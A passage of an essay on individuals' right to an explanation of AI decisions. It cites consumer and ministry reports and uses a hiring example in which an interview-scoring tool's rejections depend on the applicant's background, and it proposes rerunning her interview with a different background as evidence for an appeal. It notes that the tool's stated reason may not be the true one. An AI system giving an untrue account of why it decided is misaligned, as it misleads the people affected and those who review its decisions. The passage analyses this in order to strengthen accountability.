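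But an individual has to contest the particular decision made about her. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who don't know why a decision went against them can't challenge it when it is unfair, discriminatory or wrong. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. In the example, the applicant would learn from the published test that 30% of the rejections of applicants in front of a bare wall (180 of 600) depended on the background, but not whether hers was one of them.

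That is a good argument for giving individual reasons, but only if the reasons are true. The tool's reason gives her something specific to contest, but she could waste her appeal arguing that she showed plenty of initiative.

A better remedy in her case would be to rerun her own interview through the tool with a different background. If her score rose from 58 to 66, she would have evidence about the decision made about her that she could take to the employer or a court. The testers would need a control edit that leaves the background looking the same, and they could use the published test to choose which cue to try first. Article 86 doesn't explicitly entitle her to a rerun, although an employer could offer one as part of its explanation.
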